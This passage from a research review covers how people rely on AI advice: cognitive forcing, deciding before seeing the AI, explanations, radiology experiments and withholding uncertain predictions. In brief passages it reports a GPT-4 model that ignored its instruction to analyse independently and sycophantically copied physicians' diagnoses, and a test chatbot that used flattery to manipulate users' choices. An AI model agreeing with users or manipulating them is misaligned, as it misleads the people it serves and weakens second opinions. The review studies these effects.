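| Found the ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Gave the best full answer, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Gave the best full answer, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong full answer | n/a | 30% | 26% |

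Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong. People removed the wrongly suggested ingredient less often, and they found the right one more than three times as often. But they would have done even better without any advice. Ordinary advice cut their success on these meals by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points.

The result is weaker for the full answer, which also required choosing the best substitute. People gave more correct answers with forcing, but their overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

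### Why catching more mistakes didn't raise accuracy

Across all meals, people were almost equally accurate with forcing and with ordinary advice. This is possible because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and people seem to have used its good advice slightly less with forcing.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how accurate people were when the AI was right. People with ordinary advice found 56% of the right ingredients overall but only 8% when the AI was wrong, so they must have found about 72% when it was right. The same calculation gives about 67% for forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. This adds 4.75 points to overall accuracy and subtracts 3.75, for a net gain of one point. The loss on good advice is estimated from rounded figures, and some of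 it may be chance.

With a more accurate AI, the same two effects would lower overall accuracy. If the AI were right about 95% of the meals, gaining 19 points when it was wrong would add less than one point to overall accuracy, while losing 5 points when it was right would subtract almost five. This assumes people would respond to such an AI in the same way, which they might not. But to improve overall accuracy with such an AI, a forcing step would have to make people much better at telling good advice from bad, and this experiment doesn't show that it can.

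Even with forcing, people found the right ingredient in 57% of meals, while the AI alone would have found it in 75%.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. But only about 44 people used each design, and each of them saw just three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A hospital couldn't use these results to decide whether to make its radiologists answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

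It does suggest that answering first offers limited protection. People in that condition gave their first answer before seeing any advice, so about half of them should have found the right ingredient on the meals where the AI was wrong, as the no-AI group did. If their final answers were typical of the forcing designs, only 27% still had it after seeing the AI's suggestion, so many would have given up a correct answer they had already recorded.

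### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

Buçinca and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People also identified the right ingredient more often with the designs they rated as more difficult.

This trade-off comes from correlations between ratings and performance. The average ratings differed much less. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.78 for ordinary advice and 3.62 for forcing, and their trust at 3.91 and 3.72. Both differences could be due to chance. Forcing made the system seem more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but people didn't find the task harder. The correlation with trust may also run in the other direction, since someone who notices that the AI has missed the rice has good reason to trust it less.

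The team also asked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They measured participants' need for cognition, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and divided them into two halves by this trait. The figures below are for meals where the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition: ordinary advice | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary advice | Low: forcing |
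|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the wrongly suggested ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Gave the best full answer | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

People who enjoy thinking were already much better at the task, and they gained more from forcing on every measure. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could therefore widen the gap between them and everyone else. But both groups improved a lot at finding the ingredient to remove, by 21 points for people who enjoy thinking and 17 for the others. The evidence for unequal benefits comes mainly from the other two rows, where the gains were statistically significant for one group but not the other. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the gains differed.

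The people who gained more from forcing also liked it less. Those high in need for cognition, who enjoy difficult thinking, trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary advice and were less keen to use them, while the other group rated both about equally.

Need for cognition may matter most when advice is available on request. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) collected data from 142 people who made decisions about exercise prescriptions with several kinds of AI support. When the advice was optional, those high in need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask for it. For people who rarely ask, an on-request design is close to having no AI, so they avoid following wrong advice but also miss good advice.

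The team then used these data to train a program to choose the kind of support for each person and case. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the program chose some participants' support to maximise accuracy. These participants made more correct decisions than those given any other kind of support, including ordinary advice with an explanation. Using the same cognitive forcing for every person and case may therefore lose some of its benefit.

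### Does a forced wait make people think?

The idea of a forced wait came partly from an earlier experiment. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) argued that speed is a poor goal when an algorithm helps someone make an important decision, such as whether to grant parole. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes the studies, some online and some in person, in which people made simple visual judgments with advice from faster or slower algorithms. People followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the advice came slowly. In interviews, they said they often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

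This result is better than the meal experiment's, because people's use of good advice also increased. But Park compared good algorithms with bad ones. A radiologist whose AI is right about 95 of 100 mammograms already knows it is good. She needs to find the five mistakes, and a better sense of the system's overall quality won't help her do that.

A wait may also change what people think of the AI without making them think about the case. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) discusses a common view that people treat the time an answer takes as a clue to its quality. Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions*, found that people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and relied on them less. Participants assumed that prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they saw a person's extra time as worthwhile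 effort but gave algorithms no credit for it.

If a wait only made people distrust the AI, they would follow both its bad and its good advice less. Park's participants followed good algorithms more, so distrust can't fully explain that result. The difference may be because people can work on a picture while they wait, but may have little to work on while they wait for a prediction. Participants in the meal experiment had a picture but were also told that the AI was processing it, so either effect could have played a part.

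In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), the length of the delay before an answer changed how good people thought the answer was, even though the same language model produced every answer. The delay length didn't change how mentally demanding they found the work. If a hospital wants radiologists to think during a delay, it would be safer to tell them that the software is holding the answer back on purpose.

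### Where forcing has failed

Several later studies found no benefit from forcing. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested it with a biased AI that advised people on mental health emergencies, and forcing did not reduce the effect of the bias on people's decisions. In a 2024 experiment on AI-written text, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, writing a response before seeing the AI's did not offset the AI's errors either.

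*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a different kind of forcing step. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. Without warnings, people followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. When a separate program warned them at the moment of manipulation, this fell to 53.7%. Another group saw the same warnings but also had to write a reply to a question, which should have made them think harder. Their compliance didn't differ detectably from that of people who got no warnings.

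Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also added forcing to a warning, and never withheld the chatbot's advice. Still, the result fits poorly with the two-process account, in which more deliberate thought should help. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that writing a reply used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message. A forcing step has to direct people's effort towards the decision itself, which answering first does more directly than writing about a warning.

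### Would cheaper checking work better?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a rival account. They argue that people weigh the benefit of checking the AI's answer against the effort, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. In their view, overreliance is therefore not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

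Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiter uses the same reasoning. Weakening the AI is one way to make checking worthwhile again, but an employer could also keep the better AI and either pay more for correct answers or make the answers easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by tracing the route.

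- **Harder mazes:** When people saw only the suggested exit, they followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. Finding a way through one of these takes a long time, while tracing a highlighted route is quick. Accuracy also rose in the hardest mazes, though the team hadn't planned that analysis in advance.
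- **Harder explanations:** Some people saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who saw no route at all.
- **Obvious mistakes:** In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.
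- **Higher pay:** In a study with 114 people, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In the remaining study, 76 people showed how much money the explanations were worth to them. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing also works by reducing the effort people save when they accept the AI's answer, because having to answer first makes them do much of the work anyway. The meal experiment fits this account too. Checking the AI's list of ingredients against the photo took some effort, and participants had little reason to do it, because they earned a flat $2.50 and only the best performer in each batch got a $3 bonus.

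The two approaches may also suit different people. In the medium mazes, the highlighted route reduced overreliance more among people with a lower need for cognition, while forcing seemed to help people with a higher need for it. But this analysis was also unplanned, and the pattern didn't appear in the hardest mazes.

de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tried to combine explanation with forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw the AI's suggestion with only part of its explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. These partial explanations reduced overreliance, but according to *AI Watchdog*, they reduced it less than full explanations did. On these tasks, making people do extra work was less effective than making the AI's answer easier to check.

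Few real tasks are as easy to check as a maze. Anyone can see when a line crosses a wall, and a program that can turn the line blue where it crosses could reject the route and look for another. Software that reads mammograms can highlight the area that most influenced its answer, but the radiologist still has to judge whether that area contains a tumour. If the AI has missed a tumour elsewhere, the highlighted area won't help her find it, and she will have to read the whole scan herself.

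## Do professionals do better when they decide before seeing the AI's answer?

If a radiologist records her reading before she sees the AI's answer, the AI can't anchor that reading. But she may become attached to it, and when the AI disagrees, she has to reconsider a case she thought she had finished. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons why people find this hard. For example, they look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they dislike abandoning work they have put effort into. People who reverse a decision also tend to feel more regret, even if the reversal led to a better result.

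Answering first should make people less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Whether this helps overall may differ between amateurs and professionals, because professionals have better reason to trust their own first answers.

### Amateurs did slightly better when they answered first

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found early evidence of an advantage to answering first. Their participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk as in the meal experiment, each read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk in each from 0% to 100%. In one experiment, 1,156 participants estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In a parallel experiment, 732 participants estimated the risk that a borrower would default on a loan.

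An estimate's score was 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome. If a borrower repaid the loan, an estimated 30% chance of default scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and an estimated 50% chance scored 0.75. The table shows average scores.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People with no algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate immediately | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who answered first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
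| People who answered first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate gave the best final estimates in both tasks, but they did only slightly better than people who saw it immediately. Making the algorithm about 1% more accurate would have helped as much.

Their first estimates are more surprising. They made these without any help on the case in front of them, yet they did much better than people who had no algorithm, and about as well as people who saw its estimate immediately. Green and Chen's explanation is that they learned to make better estimates by seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases. Accuracy without help is one of the measures of engagement, so here answering first improved both engagement and joint accuracy. People would presumably have learned less from a weaker algorithm.

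Answering first didn't teach people when to distrust the algorithm. They gave its good estimates no more weight than its bad ones, so they probably didn't gain by spotting its mistakes. But they did treat black and white defendants more evenly. People who saw the algorithm's estimate immediately tended to adjust it upwards for black defendants and downwards for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.6 points among people who answered first.

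Professionals have less to learn from an exercise like this, since they have already seen thousands of cases.

### Veterinary radiologists rarely changed their answers

Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with each X-ray. The other eight saw the assessments only after giving provisional answers, which they could then revise. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or higher. To establish the correct answers, the team used earlier readings of the same X-rays by 10 to 13 radiologists and counted a finding as present if at least half had marked it.

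The radiologists who saw the AI's assessments immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The gap looks small because most findings were obviously absent and everyone agreed about them. The influence of the red triangle is easier to see in findings just above and just below the 60% line, where the AI was almost equally confident:

| AI's confidence | Marked present, AI first | Marked present, radiologist first |
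|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

Radiologists marked findings above the AI's flagging threshold more often than findings below it. The gap was 28 percentage points when they saw the flag from the start and 15 points when they answered first. Those who answered first hardly changed their answers afterwards, so most of their 15-point gap probably reflects differences in the X-rays. The other 13 points in the first group's gap look like anchoring, which mainly affected minor findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%).

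The eight radiologists who answered first made 10,560 provisional judgments and changed 70 of them, so their final answers were almost the same as they would have been without the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time.

| | AI alone | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Share of present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
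| Share of "present" answers that were correct | 52% | 42% | 39% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | n/a | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | n/a | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the correct answers are most reliable there.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill in this task because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who always answered "absent" would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group. The AI outperformed the radiologists mainly by raising fewer false alarms, although it missed slightly more of the findings that were present.

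In the last two rows, radiologists who answered first did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, as the two mechanisms predict. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first reduced overall accuracy with this AI, assuming that it was right about 94% of these findings too. Gaining 4 points on the 6% it got wrong adds about 0.2 points to overall accuracy, and losing 2 points on the rest subtracts about 1.9.

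Answering first didn't take longer, which surprised the team. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Those who answered first often spent little time on the AI's assessments, which may explain why the extra step added so little time. However, the fastest radiologist averaged about one minute per X-ray and the slowest more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference.

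The AI-first group seems to have treated disagreement with the AI as a warning. When they marked a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who answered first. Seeking a second opinion is a form of engagement, so the AI-first group may have been more engaged by this measure. These rates are rough because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

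The AI-first group also called the AI useful on 36% of the X-rays, compared with 17% for the group that answered first. On a seven-point scale, the AI-first group rated it 4.2 for helping them work faster, while the answer-first group rated it 2.5, even though both groups took the same time. Radiologists who have already finished a reading may see the AI's assessment as extra work.

### Doctors did revise their diagnoses

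*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders, the physician's answer first and the AI's answer first, with 70 US physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

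The AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with special instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave it the case and read its analysis before writing their own answers. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians worked on the case alone, using ordinary resources like Google and medical reference sites. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis, and had to revise or confirm their answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and commenting on each.

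| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the physician-first group's own score before they saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. The rise from 75% to 82% is therefore for the same physicians on the same cases, and some of it may come from taking a second look. The physicians also knew when they wrote their first answers that they would get help later. Still, 75% is a plausible baseline, because physicians without AI had a median score of 74% in an earlier trial that used the same cases.

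For the AI alone, the paper gives 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results section, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 87% appears to be the average, so it is the right one to compare with the other averages, and the 90% is probably the median rounded up. All three figures come from only 30 AI answers, five for each case. The gap between the AI alone and physicians who used it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the physicians improved on the AI.

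The three-point difference between the two orders could also be chance, because the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's treatment. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs confirmation. The groups did about equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

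Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the physicians who answered first made real use of the advice. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The physicians had to state whether they were keeping or changing each answer, and they received written arguments, while the radiologists received only flags and percentages. The physicians also had only a handful of answers to reconsider, while the radiologists had 33. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered, but the trial shows that professionals don't always stick to their first answer.

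A third of the physicians who answered first never wrote anything to the AI beyond the required text, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. They may have had less to discuss with it, or less wish to. They took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six answer-first physicians who didn't follow the procedure properly, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

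### Why the AI must not see the doctor's answer

The physician-first group may also have received worse advice. Its members gave the AI their own answers along with the case, so it could already see those answers when it began its analysis. The team instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input, but the researcher running the sessions noticed signs at the time that this wasn't working.

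Everett and colleagues examined 29 AI analyses from each group, covering two of the six cases. In the physician-first group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 analyses (48%). To estimate how often this would happen by coincidence, the team compared physicians' first answers with analyses from the AI-first group, where the AI had seen only the case. All three diagnoses appeared in one of those 29 analyses (3%). Full overlap on next steps was 52% in the physician-first group and 24% in the AI-first group. The samples are small, but the difference in diagnoses is very unlikely to be chance.

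Everett and colleagues link the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Earlier research traces this partly to a common training method that rewards answers people rate highly, since people often like answers that agree with them.

Copying makes a second opinion less useful even when the AI is very good. Suppose that a doctor is choosing between two diagnoses and is right 75% of the time, and that an AI is right 90% of the time, whether or not she is. They will agree on 70% of cases, and when they do, they will be right 96% of the time. The AI will also contradict 90% of her mistakes. Now suppose that the AI sees her answer first and simply repeats it in half of all cases:

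| | Independent AI | AI that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 70% | 85% |
| They are right when they agree | 96% | 84% |
| The AI contradicts her when she is wrong | 90% | 45% |

The AI would agree with the doctor more often, and its agreement would be weaker evidence that she was right. Her commitment to her first answer would make this worse, because she would be looking for confirmation and the AI would provide it.

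The software should give the AI the case alone and store its answer before the doctor's answer reaches it, because an instruction in the prompt is too weak a safeguard. Once both answers are fixed, a separate step can compare them. The veterinary software had this protection automatically because it analysed only the X-ray. A doctor who types her suspected diagnosis into an ordinary chatbot and asks for its opinion lacks this protection, even though she decided first.

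This flaw makes the trial hard to interpret. The AI-first group may have done better on diagnosis and next steps partly because of when physicians did their own thinking, and partly because the AI gave better advice when it hadn't seen their answers. The AI also left out the comparison table in 10% of the physician-first group's cases, so that group missed some of the intended help. If the AI hadn't seen the physicians' answers, the physician-first group might have done as well as the other group or better.

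### Wrong advice on mammograms

The veterinary study and the diagnosis trial did not control when the AI would be wrong. Several mammography experiments did, or chose cases that the AI had misread. In one of them, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), wrong suggestions misled both beginners and very experienced radiologists. Moderately experienced radiologists did almost as badly as beginners, rating 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong.

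The AI suggested categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), experienced radiologists resisted the AI's suggestion better than beginners when it was too high, but not when it was too low. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, also found that experienced readers were better at resisting false alarms. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers' ratings didn't change.

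Radiologists can check a spot that the AI has wrongly marked, but they get no such prompt when it misses a tumour. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 University of Nottingham experiment that shows the effects of both errors. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system's marks on the screen. Among the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers raised fewer false alarms than they had alone.

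The Nottingham team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second with the AI, down from 0.47 without it. That rate fell by about 6%, while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. Looking less closely may therefore explain only part of the drop in detection, although an average rate can't show whether a reader ever looked at the tumour itself.

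If she decided first, a radiologist who could find 71% of those cancers alone would record most of them before the AI's failure to flag them could mislead her. For this to help, she would still have to keep her answer after seeing that the AI's was different.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. For half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and for the other half they saw it after an initial reading. When they saw the recommendation first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they read the mammogram first, they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong recommendation 33.9%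 of the time.

The difference was only four cases out of 180, so answering first gave these radiologists almost no protection. It may have helped even less than that, because the AI-first figure can include errors the radiologists would have made alone. In the meal experiment, too, many people seem to have given up a correct first answer.

These radiologists changed their minds far more readily than the veterinary radiologists, who kept 95% of their answers when the AI disagreed, possibly because moving one step on a scale is a smaller change than adding or removing a finding. Junior radiologists gave up correct readings more often (38.3%) than the most experienced (28.3%), but each group had only two people, so the comparison is very uncertain.

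Showing a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI's answer helped more than changing the order. It cut the two error rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. All the radiologists used the heatmaps in their third and last round with the same mammograms, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The heatmaps worked about equally well in both orders, and the result still fits the idea that people catch more mistakes when checking is easier.

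Radiologists who change their answer after seeing the AI's may be trusting the AI rather than re-examining the scan. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone, reassessed them with AI, and gave reasons for any change. They changed the category about as often because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A decide-first system could ask for a reason whenever someone changes their answer. Changes based on something visible in the scan would be easier to defend than changes based on trust alone.

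### What if the radiologist never revises?

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* explains that radiologists call software a "concurrent reader" if its marks are visible during the reading and a "second reader" if they appear afterwards. In many breast screening programmes, though, the second reader is another radiologist who works independently of the first. An AI can also take that role, with a fixed rule combining the two readings. The radiologist then never sees the AI's answer, so she can't anchor on it or cling to her own answer in spite of it.

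*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with showing the AI's marks alongside the image. In two sessions at least 15 days apart, 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms, first without AI and then with its marks visible. The team simulated the independent second reader by combining each radiologist's unaided readings with the AI's. If either flagged a breast as suspicious, the woman would be called back for more tests.

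| | Cancers found | Healthy breasts correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| Radiologist with AI marks visible | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two radiologists, independently | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| Radiologist and AI, independently | 91.8% | 83.0% |

Radiologists and the AI found the most cancers, 91.8%, when the AI read independently. They would have found about 95% between them if their misses had been unrelated, so they tended to miss some of the same cancers. The rule kept almost everything that either of them found. When radiologists read with the AI's marks visible, they found only slightly more cancers than the AI did alone.

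Among the study's 30 breasts with cancer and 270 without, the independent AI would have found about two more cancers than the visible marks, but also raised about 24 more false alarms. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening. If five breasts in 1,000 had cancer, the same percentages would produce roughly 240 extra false alarms for every extra cancer found.

The simulation calls a woman back whenever the two readings differ, which is a cruder rule than screening programmes use. Programmes often send disagreements to another radiologist instead. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a version of this that several screening sites used in routine practice. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual, and if both cleared a woman but the AI flagged her scan, another radiologist made the final decision. This found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women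 screened, with very few additional call-backs. Because both original readings were complete before the AI could affect the result, it could not reduce the radiologists' effort through anchoring, but it also saved them no work.

Another arrangement does save work. A radiologist reads every scan, and the AI serves as the second reader when it agrees with the radiologist. When it disagrees, a second radiologist reads the scan. In a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms, this maintained screening performance and removed up to 87% of the second human readings.

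## When should the AI hold back its answer or show only its uncertainty?

A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer loses no information, because she still gets the answer afterward. She does lose information if the software never shows its answer, as she would with a weakened AI, but designers can limit withholding to the cases where she loses the least. Choosing those cases matters because hiding the AI's assessment of every statement made people less accurate in the fact-checking experiment.

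Suppose the AI is right on 95 of 100 mammograms. It makes two mistakes on the 90 it is confident about and three on the ten it is unsure about. If the software hides only those ten answers, the radiologist avoids three wrong answers and loses seven correct ones, but she still sees the two confident mistakes. Replacing the AI with one that is right on 70 scans would give her 25 fewer correct answers. Whether hiding the ten unsure answers is worthwhile depends on how well she reads those scans alone. She does better than the AI if she gets eight right and worse if she gets five.

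### Showing uncertainty only when the AI is unsure

A more cautious rule hides nothing. In what Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call "selective friction", the software always shows its prediction and adds a yellow flag when it is unsure. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the AI gives a probability *p* that a patient has a disease, the entropy is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

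This is 0 when the AI is certain and 1 when *p* is 50%. A hospital that set the threshold at 0.72 would flag every scan with *p* between about 20% and 80%.

Sargeant and colleagues are unsure whether such flags improve decisions, and experiments on related displays give some reasons for doubt. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer, but their performance still fell slightly. How a system displays uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on words or parts of words in an AI's text made people agree with the AI more, without helping them find its errors. A more structured display led people to click fewer links and search the web less, seemingly because they relied on the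 AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking.

Uncertainty displays are also much less useful when poorly calibrated. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by only 2%. Even a well-calibrated AI makes some confident mistakes. A radiologist who gets used to the yellow flag may look less carefully at the 90 scans without one, including the two that the AI confidently misread.

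### Telling people that the AI has deferred

The software can instead hide its prediction and show only that it has deferred to the person. This is close to showing uncertainty alone, since people learn that the case was difficult for the AI.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Movement triggers the cameras, and about seven in ten images contain no animal. The AI filters out the empty images and defers to people when its score falls in a range where they are more likely to be right. It deferred on about 1% of images, which would leave people roughly 1,000 to check each month instead of 109,000.

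The team showed 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online and asked them whether each image contained an animal. Everyone saw 20 images with each of four messages. The team chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. The last two figures in the table are estimates from the published averages.

| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
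| The AI's prediction | about 57% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder, although they didn't measure how long people took. Another possible reason is that participants, who didn't know that the AI had deferred on every image, assumed that images without a notice were easy and looked at them less carefully. If so, the notice would help less in a system where people see only deferred images.

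Showing the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on images the AI had misread and raised it by 5.1 points on the others. If those effects held, showing the prediction would raise overall accuracy when the AI was right on more than 63% of the images it deferred. The Serengeti AI was right on about 58%. The radiologist's AI is right on seven of its ten unsure scans, so with the same effects she would do slightly better if she saw its answers. But she may respond to advice quite differently from amateurs looking for animals.

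### When people read silence as an answer

Researchers usually test withholding rules in simulations that combine people's unaided answers with the AI's. These simulations assume that people who see "the AI has deferred" will decide as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption with 259 clinicians.

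The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition has its own standard treatment. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. Clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw every score. For the other group, the team hid all the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The team knew which scores were wrong because they already knew the diagnoses. A real system has to estimate this, so the experiment shows the best case for withholding.

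These results cover only the scores that the rule selected for hiding:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the AI's mostly wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

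Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence to mean "probably not", although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't. The scores that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to other conditions, which couldn't happen in the wildlife experiment because each image had only one question. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

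A decide-first workflow would remove part of this problem, because clinicians would record their diagnoses before learning which scores the AI had hidden. Knowing that a score was hidden could then affect only their revisions.

Withholding predictions can also treat groups unequally. An AI tends to be less certain about groups that are rare in its training data, so a rule that hides uncertain predictions will hide more predictions about them. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of loan applicants sent to manual review, who wait longer and depend more on the judgment of one loan officer. They argue that both hiding and flagging uncertain predictions could be unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom, but that flagging is easier to defend because the decision-maker still sees the prediction.

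### Why true information can make decisions worse

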